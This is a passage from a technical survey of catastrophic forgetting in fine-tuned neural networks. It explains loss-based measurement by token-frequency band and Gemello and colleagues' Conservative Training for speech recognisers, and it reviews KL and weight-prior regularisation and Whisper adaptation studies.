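Accuracy is less informative for language models, because several next words are often reasonable and the model may rank the right one second or tenth. Researchers usually measure the loss on a fixed collection of text instead. *A Deafening Silence* defines forgetting as

average over old domains d of [L_after(d) − L_base(d)]

where L_base is the pretrained model's loss in nats per token and L_after is the loss after fine-tuning. The domain of the new data stays out of the average. A rise of 0.1 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) has fallen by about 10%, and a rise of 0.69 nats means that it has halved.

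Loss per token can be compared within one model, but not between models that divide text into tokens differently. OLMo-2-1B had a loss of 2.59 nats per token on Korean and 2.46 on English, so it appears to predict the two languages almost equally well. Measured per byte, however, OLMo had the highest loss on Korean of the four model families in the study.

Loss might rise because a model's probabilities have changed slightly, even if the model has kept its abilities. *A Deafening Silence* checked this by comparing ordinary training on mathematics with training under a modified optimiser. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the modified optimiser removed 74% of the forgetting measured by loss and 84% of the forgetting measured by accuracy on five benchmarks. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, both figures were 49%. Loss therefore seems a reasonable guide to ability, though two models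 are a small sample.

Average loss can hide what happens to rare outputs, just as average accuracy does. The solution is to group the positions in the old text into bands by how often their correct token occurs as a correct answer in the new data (never, 1 to 9 times, 10 to 99 times, and so on). The change in average loss is the sum of the bands' changes, each weighted by the band's share of the positions. If tokens that never occur in the new data make up 2% of the positions and their loss rises by 3 nats, they add 0.06 nats to the average. A fall of 0.05 nats on the other 98% cancels most of that, so the average rises by only about 0.01 nats, although the typical probability of an absent token has fallen twentyfold.

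Chung and Kim (2025) trained language models from scratch with different vocabulary sizes in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*. When they enlarged the vocabulary from about 24,000 to 196,000 tokens, the overall loss fell from 3.179 to 3.136 nats, but the loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.183 to 13.399. The overall loss fell because the 2,500 most frequent words accounted for nearly 75% of it. The models started from random weights, so they had nothing to forget, but fine-tuning can lower the overall loss while raising the loss on rare words for the same reason.

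*Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) also suggests that averaging may mask losses on less frequent tokens. The paper counts how often the correct token is the model's top choice. This measure detects when the model stops getting a token right, but it misses a drop in probability from 5% to 0.01% if the token was never the top choice, as is true of many rare tokens. The loss in each frequency band shows this drop.

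A larger rise in the "never" band is weak evidence about the cause. Tokens missing from the new data also tend to be rare in the old text and to appear in passages on different subjects, so damage to the hidden layers could also affect them most. A fairer comparison is between tokens that appear in the new data and tokens that don't, matched by how common they were in the old text and how hard they were for the pretrained model to predict.

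### Scoring and sampling

In all the measurements so far, the tester supplies the input and reads off the probability the model gives to the correct output. A single run of the network gives this probability, even if it has fallen from one in a thousand to one in a million. The tester can instead let the model generate answers and count how often an output occurs. If it never occurs in n independent samples, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/n, by the same calculation as for outputs missing from a small dataset.

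Bringing that limit down to one in a million takes about three million samples. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that finding no side effects doesn't prove a treatment never causes them.

The sampling settings also affect the count. At temperature 1, the program draws tokens with the model's own probabilities, while lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. If one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, a temperature of 0.6 reduces the second token's chance to about one in 2,000. Many programs also draw only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, so the second token never appears in any number of samples. Harmon and colleagues used both settings, which are common and suit a test of what users will see. Temperature 1 with no cut-off is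 the right choice for estimating the model's own probabilities.

Sampling catches failures that scoring can miss. When a tester scores the last word of a sentence, the model is given all the earlier words, whereas in generation it has to produce them itself. Drops in probability also multiply across a phrase, so if the probability of each of three tokens falls from 50% to 25%, the probability of the whole phrase falls from 12.5% to 1.6%. But changes of format also affect generated answers. Harmon and colleagues describe models trained on code that might answer a question about a US president and then continue with program code, which made the answer hard to extract.

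Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They trained models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on sequences that kept some of these expansions and deleted the rest. At each checkpoint they sampled sequences at temperature 1 and counted the deleted expansions. They also scored three fixed sets of test sequences. The first contained only kept expansions, the second contained only deleted ones, and the third had deleted expansions in the context but a kept one as the correct continuation. A model that no longer generates the deleted expansions may still do well on the third set if it can use them as context.

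### Word error rate on a general task

In speech recognition, the most common check for forgetting is to compare the word error rate on general recordings before and after adaptation. This measures what users care about, but it detects missing outputs only indirectly. A recogniser with senone outputs combines their probabilities with a pronunciation dictionary and a language model that gives likely word sequences higher scores. If the recogniser has lost "zh", the language model may still recover "measure" from the words around it, leaving the error rate unchanged. In another sentence, one wrong sound could lead to several wrong words.

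Losing a rare sound also has little effect on the error rate. If one word in 200 contains the sound and the recogniser gets all of those words wrong, the error rate rises by only half a percentage point. The general recordings also usually differ from the adaptation data in speaker, microphone, subject and accent, and the network may have got worse at handling any of these. A rise in the error rate is therefore evidence of forgetting in the broad sense, but does not identify the cause.

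A more direct test uses new sentences from the same speaker, half with words that contain the missing sounds and half with equally common words that don't. If errors rise mainly on the first half, the missing sounds are probably the reason. For senone networks, the tester can also compare the probabilities of the correct senones frame by frame, but the labels depend on how well an existing recogniser lines up the recording with its transcript.

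### A minimal protocol

A study that sets out to measure the suppression of rare outputs needs at least the following:

1. Test the pretrained model on the same items with the same settings. Rare outputs often had low recall before fine-tuning, and only the change can count as forgetting.
2. Count how often each output is the correct answer in the fine-tuning data, and fix the groups before looking at the results. *A Deafening Silence* treats tokens with fewer than 1,000 occurrences in 40 million as under-exposed. A separate group for zero occurrences is useful because those outputs never get an upward push.
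3. Report each group separately, with the number of test items in it. For a classifier this means accuracy among all outputs and within the group, and for a language model the loss in each frequency band.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds. *A Deafening Silence* compared how much forgetting its modified optimiser removed with and without weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights. With three seeds, the runs with weight decay led by 39.2% to 29.0%. With six seeds, the runs without it led by 38.4% to 32.7%.
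5. Measure at several checkpoints and state the planned length of the run. One model with 6.9 billion parameters had forgotten 0.24 nats after 40 million tokens of a run planned for 160 million. In runs planned to end at 40 million, where the step size had already shrunk, it had forgotten 0.11 nats.
6. Report learning on the new task beside forgetting, since a model that never trains forgets nothing. In one of the same study's comparisons, a penalty for departing from the pretrained model's predictions removed about 96% of the forgetting, along with 95% to 98% of the learning.

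## Speech recognition: what adaptation does to speech sounds it does not hear

In the mid-2000s, engineers at Loquendo, an Italian speech technology company, adapted a commercial recogniser to narrow tasks such as spoken digits and found that the adaptation data lacked some speech sounds. In work from 2006, Gemello and colleagues measured how much this adaptation damaged recognition of general speech and tested a remedy.

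Their recogniser was a hybrid, in which a neural network scores phonetic units and a hidden Markov model assembles them into words. The hidden Markov model represents each word as a chain of states, with one or two states per unit. At every frame the chain either stays in its current state or moves to the next, and the recogniser searches for the words whose chains best match the network's scores. Loquendo's network had two hidden layers of about 300 units each and output probabilities for 600 to 1,000 phonetic units, depending on the language.

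Such a network can have more than 300,000 weights, usually too many to retrain on a small dataset. Engineers therefore often leave the network unchanged and insert one new layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix A and adds a vector b. The layer is called a linear input network (LIN) if it transforms the network's input, or a linear hidden network (LHN) if it transforms the output of a hidden layer, in Loquendo's case the last one. As Bell and colleagues explain, A starts as the identity matrix and b as zero, so the new layer has no effect until training changes it.

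An LHN leaves the weight vectors of the output layer alone, which might seem to protect the missing units. It doesn't, because all the units receive their features through the same matrix A. One gradient step on A changes the logit of unit k on an input x by

Δz_k(x) = −η · Σ_i (h(x_i) · h(x)) · Σ_j (w_k · w_j)(p_j(x_i) − t_j(x_i))

where t_j is the target for unit j and the features h are those that enter the LHN. As with any training that moves the features, the errors on all units count, here in proportion to the inner products of their weight vectors with that of k. An LHN can therefore lower the logit of a missing unit that already had almost no probability.

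### An artificial task with 16 classes

Gemello and colleagues first studied the damage on a problem simple enough to plot. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and 16 outputs learned to assign points in a plane to 16 rectangular regions, with 2,500 training points per class. They then moved the border between classes 6 and 7 to the left and adapted the network on 5,000 points from those two classes only.

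Average accuracy over the 16 classes fell from 95.9% to 83.1% when adaptation changed all the weights, to 65.4% with an LHN, and to 42.6% with a LIN. Accuracy on classes 6 and 7 was at least 95.7% in every case.

Plots of the network's decision regions show classes 6 and 7 spreading into their neighbours. When all the weights changed, the regions of the other classes also moved left, even those far from the new border. The LIN had only six adjustable parameters (four weights and two biases), so it could move the border between 6 and 7 only by transforming the whole plane. The resulting misplaced regions largely explain its poor result.

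### Conservative Training

Gemello and colleagues replaced a missing unit's target of zero with the probability that the original network gives the unit on that frame. They called this Conservative Training. If o_i is the original network's output for unit i, the targets are

- t_i = o_i if unit i is missing from the adaptation data
- t_i = 1 − (the sum of o_j over all missing units j) if i is the correct unit
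- t_i = 0 if i is any other unit in the data.

The method needs a copy of the original network but none of the original recordings. As an example, suppose the adaptation data contains "sh" and "s" but neither "zh" nor "oy", and the current frame is an "sh". The gradient on each logit is again the current probability minus the target:

| Unit | Original probability | Ordinary target | Ordinary gradient | Conservative target | Conservative gradient |
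|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sh" (correct) | 0.80 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| "s" | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| "zh" (missing) | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| "oy" (missing) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

Under Conservative Training, the first step does not directly raise or lower "zh" or "oy". If later steps lower "zh" below 0.12 on this frame, its gradient becomes negative and training raises it again.

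The rule also preserves some of the original network's mistakes. If a speaker's "sh" sounds so much like "zh" that the original network gives 60% to "zh", 30% to "sh" and 10% to "s", the targets are 0.60 for "zh" and 0.40 for "sh". These targets train the network to keep choosing "zh". The rule doesn't protect rare outputs either, because a unit that occurs even once counts as present, so its target is zero on every frame outside that occurrence.

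In the artificial task, Conservative Training recovered much of the lost accuracy. The columns below for the 14 missing classes follow from the published figures if each class has equal weight in the average. Before adaptation, those classes also averaged 95.9%.

| What adaptation changed | Ordinary targets, all 16 classes | Ordinary targets, 14 missing classes | Conservative Training, all 16 classes | Conservative Training, 14 missing classes |
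|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 83.1% | 80.8% | 89.8% | 88.9% |
| LIN | 42.6% | 34.7% | 69.0% | 65.2% |
| LHN | 65.4% | 60.7% | 86.7% | 85.4% |

Albesano, Gemello and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptation of Artificial Neural Networks Avoiding Catastrophic Forgetting*, report the same experiments and add a form of replay. They mixed 7,635 of the original 40,000 training points into the adaptation data, choosing points near the borders of the missing classes. Average accuracy rose to 96.8% when all weights were adapted and also with an LHN, so either version could represent both the new border and the 14 old classes. With a LIN, the same points gave only 68.6%, about the same as Conservative Training. The LIN's six parameters were probably too few to fit both the new border and the old classes.

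### City names, command words and digits

The speech experiments adapted Loquendo's Italian recogniser to three tasks. One used 53,713 recordings of 9,325 city names, from a directory assistance service. Another used 6,189 recordings of 30 command words. The third, Aurora-3, had 2,951 recordings of connected digits spoken in cars. Gemello and colleagues tested each adapted recogniser on its own task and on general Italian speech with a large vocabulary. These are the word error rates, in percent:

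| Adaptation | City names: own task | City names: general speech | Commands: own task | Commands: general speech | Digits: own task | Digits: general speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 29.3 | 3.8 | 29.3 | 24.0 | 29.3 |
| All weights | 10.5 | 36.3 | 3.2 | 63.9 | 10.7 | 126.6 |
| LIN | 11.2 | 36.3 | 3.4 | 42.7 | 11.0 | 108.6 |
| LIN, Conservative Training | 12.4 | 36.5 | 3.4 | 35.2 | 15.3 | 42.1 |
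| LHN | 9.6 | 40.6 | 2.1 | 63.7 | 9.8 | 152.1 |
| LHN, Conservative Training | 10.1 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 45.3 | 10.4 | 44.2 |

The damage was greatest for the task with the smallest vocabulary. With an LHN, the error rate on general speech rose by 11 percentage points after adaptation to city names, 34 after command words and 123 after digits. The thousands of city names contain most of the sounds of Italian, but the names of the ten digits contain few of them. Conservative Training reduced the three increases to 11, 16 and 15 points. This is roughly what one would expect if it removed the harm from missing sounds but not the harm from other specialisation, such as to noise or speaking style. However, the tasks also differed in recording conditions and amount of data, so vocabulary isn't the only possible explanation.

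The remedy did not improve recognition of general speech after adaptation to city names. It also raised the error rate on the target tasks by 0.2 to 0.6 points with an LHN, and on the digits from 11.0% to 15.3% with a LIN.

When no unit is missing, Conservative Training uses the same targets as ordinary training, so any difference it makes beyond chance must come from the missing units. Gemello and colleagues adapted English recognisers to eight speakers, using 40 sentences from each, and tested them on new sentences from the same speakers. In one set-up, ordinary LIN adaptation raised the word error rate from 10.8% to 11.6%, while Conservative Training lowered it to 9.7%. They think Conservative Training helped because the network did not adopt the unit frequencies of a small sample. With a larger network, the two kinds of target gave nearly the same result, 7.6% and 7.7%.

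### What the error rates leave open

These results are good evidence that zero targets for missing units cause much of the damage, but weaker evidence about what form the damage takes. Conservative Training ties hundreds of outputs to their old values on every adaptation frame, which limits changes in the shared layers as well as falls in the missing units' probabilities. In the artificial task, it reduced both the movement of distant regions and the spread of classes 6 and 7. It could therefore help as much when a network's features have shifted as when only some scores have fallen.

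The word error rate can't distinguish these cases either. The recogniser adapted to digits had a word error rate of 152.1%, so it must have added at least 52 words for every 100 spoken, because substitutions and omissions together can't exceed 100. It may have output several short words in place of one long word whose sounds it no longer recognised, or mistaken silence or background noise for speech. Gemello and colleagues did not count the missing units or report probabilities for individual units.

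Later researchers accepted this mechanism and tried to reduce the number of outputs missing from the adaptation data. In *Speaker Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks Using a Hierarchy of Output Layers*, Price, Iso and Shinoda (2014) added a layer that maps thousands of context-dependent states to a small set of phonetic classes. They adapted the network through that layer and then removed it. With about 60 seconds of speech, this reduced the character error rate on a Japanese voice search task by a relative 5%.

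Huang and colleagues kept the senone outputs and added a second output layer for 42 basic speech sounds. Ten sentences covered more than 90% of these sounds, while even 40 sentences covered far less than 90% of the senones. The second layer lowered the word error rate after 40 sentences from 8.22% to 7.89%.

Their results also show that missing outputs do not always make recognition measurably worse. The word error rate without adaptation was 8.84%, so ordinary LHN adaptation on 40 sentences had improved it. After adaptation on a single sentence, it was 8.79%. A sentence with 60 speech sounds can contain only about 180 of the 2,022 senones, so over 90% of the outputs were missing from the adaptation data, yet the recogniser got no worse on that speaker. Either any suppression was too weak to outweigh the benefits of adaptation, or the language model compensated for it.

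### End-to-end recognisers

Most recent recognisers are end-to-end systems, in which one network converts audio directly into text. In Whisper, an encoder turns the audio into features, and a decoder predicts the next token from these features and the tokens it has already produced. The tokens are about 52,000 pieces of words, plus special markers such as those for the language, the time and the absence of speech. An adaptation set can contain every sound of a language and still lack most of these tokens.

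Majumdar, Acharya and colleagues (2023), in *Damage Control During Domain Adaptation for Transducer Based Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran an experiment similar to the command-word one. They took a recogniser trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks and fine-tuned it on recordings of 35 single words. Accuracy on these words rose from 60% to 96%, but the word error rate on audiobooks rose from 5.12% to 51.08%. When they fine-tuned the same recogniser on full sentences in British and Irish dialects, the error rate on audiobooks rose only to 7.68% on average, even though training lasted 10,000 steps instead of 600 at the same learning rate.

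A narrow vocabulary again did more damage than a new way of speaking. But the single-word recordings were at most one second long, so the recogniser may also have adapted to very short utterances. Majumdar and colleagues didn't test words inside and outside the list separately.

Adaptation to a new language can cause an even larger collapse. *MEUSLI* (2026) describes a recogniser for 28 languages that feeds speech features into a large language model. After plain fine-tuning on Ukrainian, the word error rate rose from 4.09% to 90.34% on Spanish and from 8.68% to 100.6% on Polish, and the system produced Ukrainian tokens instead of the correct ones. Ukrainian transcripts are in Cyrillic, so they contain very few of the tokens that Spanish and Polish need. Mixing in 1,000 recordings per old language brought the error rates close to their original values, while the error rate on Ukrainian rose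 only from 16.34% to 17.56%. *Unified Gradient Projection* (2026) likewise reports severe losses on old languages after plain fine-tuning of Whisper.

A special marker makes it possible to separate two parts of such a loss. Whisper begins each transcript by predicting which language it is hearing, unless the user supplies the answer. Kwok, Yip and Chng (2024), in *Continual Learning Optimizations for Auto-regressive Decoder of Multilingual ASR systems*, fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on Esperanto and tested it on English both ways:

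| Training on Esperanto | English error rate, language supplied | English error rate, language not supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.57% | 14.57% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 68.99% | 90.55% |
| Penalty on changing weights important for English | 15.64% | 88.91% |

Starting the decoder from the correct language marker removes about 28% of the added error after plain fine-tuning, but nearly all of it after fine-tuning with the penalty. The model trained with the penalty could therefore still transcribe English almost as well as before, but the rise of a new output led it to choose the wrong language at the start. Kwok and colleagues explain that the penalty doesn't cover the weights of the newly added Esperanto marker, and that the adapted model leans towards new languages when it is uncertain.

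They also tried to protect missing tokens directly by freezing the weight vectors of all ordinary tokens that don't occur in the new language. English errors fell from 15.46% to 14.96%, a small gain but more than half of the 0.89 points that separated the model from its original score. The model was also replaying an hour of English, so English tokens appeared as correct answers and the push against them was already weak. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the jump to 68.99% came from the tokens' own weights. *CL-MASR* (2023), a benchmark for adding languages to recognisers, suggests another reason for the damage. Whisper's languages share one set of tokens, so training on a new language can also change the weights of tokens that the old languages use.

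Freezing the output layer isn't enough to prevent forgetting. In *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition*, Xiao, Mahmudi and colleagues (2026) adapted Whisper to Lelepa, a Pacific language, with 3.55 hours of speech. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. The word error rate on English rose from 15.68% to 18.27% when they adapted only the decoder, and to 31.26% when they adapted only the encoder, which left the whole decoder, including the output layer, unchanged.

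Xiao and colleagues conclude that adapting the encoder destroys acoustic features that all languages need. That is plausible, but the training loss reaches the encoder through the decoder's token probabilities, so the encoder may have learned to produce features that make the unchanged decoder give English tokens low probability. Testing this would require training a new decoder or output layer on the adapted encoder's features. The decoder-only version also learned less Lelepa, with a character error rate of 34.68% against 29.87%, which may explain some of the difference in forgetting.

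Majumdar and colleagues found a different pattern with the 35 single words. Small trainable modules in the encoder gave 93% accuracy on the words and an error rate of 18.17% on audiobooks. Modules just before the output layer did worse on both, with 81% accuracy and a 40.16% error rate. The training schedules differed, but the two studies suggest that the location of the damage depends on the new data. Lelepa required new acoustic features, while the single words were ordinary English.

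### Markers that fine-tuning removes

Whisper's special markers also allow a more direct test, because a tester can measure the probability of one output on an input where it is clearly right. Akeret (2026) did this for the "no speech" marker in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*. On silent audio, the original model gave the marker a probability of more than 90%. After LoRA fine-tuning on Swiss German television and other broadcasts, the probability was 8.8%. The marker's log-odds therefore fell by at least 4.5.

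The marker was probably almost never a correct answer in the new data. Akeret had removed clips that were more than half silent, and the rest typically began with only 0.04 seconds of silence. The test recordings began with an average of 1.92 seconds of silence, and during this silence the adapted model often produced common German phrases from its training data, such as "Es ist" ("It is").

Training the model to match the original Whisper's outputs as well as the subtitles prevented these invented phrases in all 5,750 test recordings. A later set of runs, which reduced the scale of the LoRA update tenfold, also prevented them in every recording. Akeret considers this reduction the decisive change. But the later runs also made other changes, including label smoothing, which gives every output a small positive target, so they don't show which change protected the marker.

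Whisper can lose its ability to predict timestamps in a similar way. In *Fine-tuning Whisper on Low-Resource Languages for Real-World Applications*, Timmel, Paonessa and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it on single Swiss German sentences without timestamps, and it stopped predicting them. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text, rose from 64.15 to 77.38 on similar sentences but fell from 63.61 to 47.57 on longer television recordings. The missing timestamps can't explain the whole drop, because a separate program supplied the timing in this test. Training on sentences joined into longer recordings, with timestamps, recovered part of the lost score.

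A model can also keep producing an output that is missing from the fine-tuning data. *Extending Whisper with prompt tuning to target-speaker ASR* (2023) adapted Whisper to pick out one voice among several by training a small set of added input vectors. The training transcripts had no punctuation, capital letters or timestamps. The adapted model stopped using punctuation and capitals but still produced reliable timestamps.

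The difference may lie in the contexts in which training pushed these outputs down. Wherever a comma belonged, the transcript had the next word instead, so training penalised the comma where it should have appeared. Whisper has a separate mode for text without timestamps, and training in that mode need not have much effect on the mode with timestamps. Replacing the transcripts with ones written by the original Whisper restored punctuation and capitals with almost no loss of accuracy.

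## Keeping the old outputs in the training objective

Gemello and colleagues' Conservative Training protects only the outputs that never occur in the adaptation data. *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2013) proposed a penalty that covers every output. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a given input, the divergence is the sum of o_k log(o_k/p_k) over all outputs k, where o_k is the pretrained network's probability for output k and p_k is that of the network being trained. It is zero when the two networks give the same probabilities.

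The new objective is (1 − ρ) times the cross-entropy loss plus ρ times the KL divergence, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. The pretrained probabilities are constants, so the only part of the divergence that training can change is the sum of −o_k log p_k. This is itself a cross-entropy, with o_k as the target. The two terms therefore merge into one cross-entropy with the target

t_k = (1 − ρ)·y_k + ρ·o_k

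where y_k is 1 for the correct output and 0 for the others. Like Conservative Training, the method doesn't need the original training data.

With ρ = 0.5, the "sh" frame from the Conservative Training example gets these targets:

| Unit | Original probability | Conservative target | KL target | First KL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sh" (correct) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| "s" | 0.07 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
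| "zh" (missing) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| "oy" (missing) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

### Where an unobserved output settles

The gradient on the logit of an unobserved output is p_k − ρ·o_k. At the start p_k equals o_k, so the gradient is (1 − ρ)·o_k and training still pushes the output down, though less strongly than it would without the old outputs in the objective. The gradient reaches zero when the probability falls to ρ times its old value, and below that point training raises the probability. Conservative Training instead keeps the probability at its old value.

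If the network fits its targets perfectly, the loss on an unobserved output rises by log(1/ρ) nats, which is 0.69 nats for ρ = 0.5 and 2.77 nats for ρ = 0.0625. The probabilities of all the unobserved outputs shrink by the same factor, so their ranking among themselves doesn't change. Under ordinary training, the loss on an unobserved output can rise without limit.

The bias-only model, in which a missing output's probability followed p0/(1 + p0·t), now gives

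p(t) = ρ·p0 / (1 − (1 − ρ)·exp(−ρ·p0·t))

With ρ = 0.5, an output that starts at 0.01 falls to 0.0072 at t = 100 and 0.0050 at t = 1,000. Without the penalty, it falls to 0.0050 at t = 100 and 0.0009 at t = 1,000.

Most speech researchers have judged the penalty by the error rate on the new speaker or task. Yu and colleagues report relative error reductions of 2% to 30%, but they compare against the unadapted recogniser, so the figures include the benefit of adaptation itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Evaluation of Speaker Adaptation on DNN based Acoustic Model*, adapted a recogniser with 5,795 senones to ten speakers of accented Mandarin. On average, fine-tuning with the penalty worked better than plain fine-tuning, which began to overfit with more than 200 sentences. The best ρ was between 0.0625 and 0.25, depending on the amount of data.

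With values that low, an unobserved senone can lose between three quarters and fifteen sixteenths of its probability. Engineers may end up with such low values because they tune ρ on the new speaker's validation data, which contains few of the missing outputs and so gives little reason to protect them.

In *Speaker Adaptation for End-to-End CTC Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) adapted a recogniser whose outputs were about 27,000 whole words. Two hundred sentences from a speaker contain only about 3,000 of those words. With that much data, the best weight for the penalty was zero, which gave a word error rate of 15.86%, against 17.24% before adaptation. Adding a second output layer for letters, nearly all of which occur even in a small dataset, lowered the rate to 15.38%. Training on the letters alone did about as well, although it doesn't directly raise or lower any word's probability.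 Li and colleagues see the letter layer as a solution to missing outputs, but they didn't report errors separately for words inside and outside the adaptation data.

*Fast and accurate factorized neural transducer for text adaption* (2022) adapts a speech recogniser to new subjects using text alone. Without a KL penalty, accuracy on general recordings dropped considerably. A penalty with a weight of 0.1 clearly reduced this drop and raised the error rate on the new subjects only very slightly.

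### Inputs outside the fine-tuning data

The KL targets apply only to inputs in the fine-tuning data. If those recordings contain no "zh", any protection the targets give the model's recognition of "zh" has to carry over from similar sounds.

Keeping the old outputs in the training objective can keep the answer on a rare output correct if only the output layer changes. In the earlier example, the network gave "sh" 85% and "zh" 10% on "sh" frames, and one ordinary training step moved "zh" from 2 logits ahead of "sh" to 0.25 behind on a true "zh" frame. With ρ = 0.5, the targets on the "sh" frames are 92.5% for "sh" and 5% for "zh". Reaching them lowers "zh" by 0.78 logits relative to "sh" on those frames. If the "sh" frames are all alike and their inner product with the true "zh" frame is 0.9, "zh" falls by 0.70 logits on the true "zh" frame, so it still leads by 1.30 and the answer remains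 correct.

When the hidden layers train as well, the network can match its old probabilities on every adaptation frame and still change its outputs on other inputs. Bell and colleagues describe a variant that trains a second network to distinguish the adapted features from the original ones and penalises any difference it detects. This protects the features more directly, but only on the adaptation frames.

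A more complete remedy is to compute the penalty on other inputs. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, started with a network that writes captions for photographs and had it play a game with people. A person described one of four similar images, the network guessed which one, and the network then took a few training steps on the correct pairing. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 93% after six rounds. The training objective included a KL penalty computed on random photographs from outside the game. This penalty needs images but no human captions.

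To measure forgetting, Hawkins and colleagues adapted the network to one set of images and tested it on others. Accuracy on the other sets fell by 10% without the penalty and by 2% with it. They did not try the same penalty on the game's own images, so the experiment shows that the method reduces forgetting but not how much the outside photographs contributed.

Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, use the same idea with text. They taught language models an invented verb, "blorked", from ten sentence patterns and a handful of nouns, a dataset that leaves out almost the whole vocabulary. At every update, they added a KL penalty on 100 random sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of books. They report no runs without the penalty, so their study doesn't show what effect it had.

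Their penalty also reverses the roles of the two models, which protects rare outputs less. It sums p_k log(p_k/o_k), whereas Yu and colleagues sum o_k log(o_k/p_k). Suppose an output falls from 1% to 0.01% while the others keep their relative proportions. The penalty of Yu and colleagues is then 0.036 nats, and it keeps growing as the probability falls. The reversed penalty is 0.0095 nats and cannot exceed 0.0101, even if the output disappears. It also pushes the output's logit up about 20 times more weakly. A model can therefore have a low reversed penalty even after losing many of its rare outputs.

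### The old model's mistakes

A penalty that keeps the network close to its old probabilities can also preserve its old errors. In the earlier example of a speaker whose "sh" sounds like "zh", the original network gave 60% to "zh" and 30% to "sh", and Conservative Training kept "zh" more probable. KL regularisation with ρ = 0.5 sets targets of 30% for "zh" and 65% for "sh", which corrects the error. With ρ = 0.8 the targets are 48% and 44%, so the error remains.

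Meng, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Teacher-Student Learning*, tried to keep only the correct part of the old model's knowledge. Where the original recogniser's top choice was right, its probabilities became the whole target. Where it was wrong, the target was the ordinary label. They adapted to seven speakers with 200 sentences each:

| Adaptation | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 13.95% |
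| Ordinary labels | 13.20% |
| KL, ρ = 0.2 | 12.61% |
| KL, ρ = 0.5 | 12.54% |
| KL, ρ = 0.8 | 13.17% |
| Old probabilities where right, labels where wrong | 12.17% |

When Meng and colleagues left out the frames that the recogniser already gets right and trained only on the mistakes, performance got worse. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting. The correct frames have no gradient at the start, but they evidently keep the model close to its old outputs once the other frames begin to change the weights. The method still gives missing outputs a target of zero wherever the old model was wrong, and those may be the frames on which a missing output had a high probability.

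### Penalties on the weights

Engineers can also restrict how far the weights move. An L2 penalty towards the pretrained weights adds to the loss λ/2 times the sum of the squared changes in the weights. The penalty doesn't depend on the input, so it also restrains the network on sounds that the new data lacks. However, Hawkins and colleagues point out that small changes in a neural network's weights can cause large changes in its behaviour.

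In the bias-only model, this penalty protects rare missing outputs more than common ones. A missing output's bias stops falling once it has dropped by p_k/λ. With λ = 0.001, an output that starts at 1% ends at about 0.17%, while one that starts at 0.01% loses only 9% of its probability. KL regularisation would shrink both by the same factor.

Liao, an engineer at Google, tested an L2 penalty of this kind when adapting speech recognisers to individual speakers. Adaptation helped smaller networks significantly, but the largest gained little.

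An ordinary L2 penalty treats all weights alike. Huang and colleagues instead estimated from data how freely each one should move. They adapted a linear hidden network (LHN) separately to every speaker in the original training set. Across speakers, the values of the weights followed roughly a bell curve. They therefore gave each weight w_i a Gaussian prior with the mean μ_i and variance σ_i² of those values, and minimised

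cross-entropy + (λ/2) · Σ_i (w_i − μ_i)² / σ_i²

This is maximum a posteriori (MAP) adaptation, which looks for the most probable weights given both the prior and the new data. It penalizes changes more heavily in weights that vary little between speakers. For example, the penalty for moving a weight 0.05 from its mean is 100 times larger if its standard deviation is 0.01 than if it is 0.1.

An L2 penalty towards the pretrained weights is the special case in which each mean is the weight's starting value and all the variances are equal. Setting every mean to zero and every variance to one gives the plain L2 penalty, which pulls weights towards zero. That would work badly for an LHN, because it starts as an identity matrix and shrinking it to zero would erase the features.

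The word error rate before adaptation was 8.84%. The prior helped most when there was more data:

| Sentences per speaker | LHN with prior | LHN alone | Gain from the prior (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.54% | 8.59% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 8.52% | 8.52% | 0 |
| 20 | 8.12% | 8.31% | 0.19 |
| 40 | 7.92% | 8.22% | 0.30 |

With 40 sentences, an LHN with KL regularisation reached 8.15%. These differences are small. If the 320 test sentences averaged 17 words, KL regularisation and the prior differed by about 12 words in 5,400, and the gain from the prior with five sentences was about three words.

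Huang and colleagues didn't measure whether the prior keeps unseen senones from being suppressed, and the table gives little support to the idea that it works this way. Five sentences leave out far more senones than 40 do, so if the prior worked mainly by protecting unseen senones, it should help most with five sentences. But five sentences also change the network less, which leaves less damage to prevent.

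A second prior, intended for very small datasets, groups the senones by the part of the speech sound they represent and pulls the weight vectors in each group towards a common average. A senone missing from the data can then be adjusted along with the others in its group, as in older Gaussian recognisers that shared adjustments. The error rate fell from 8.54% to 8.48% with five sentences and from 8.52% to 8.45% with ten, which is again a difference of only a few words.

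### Replay and pseudo-rehearsal

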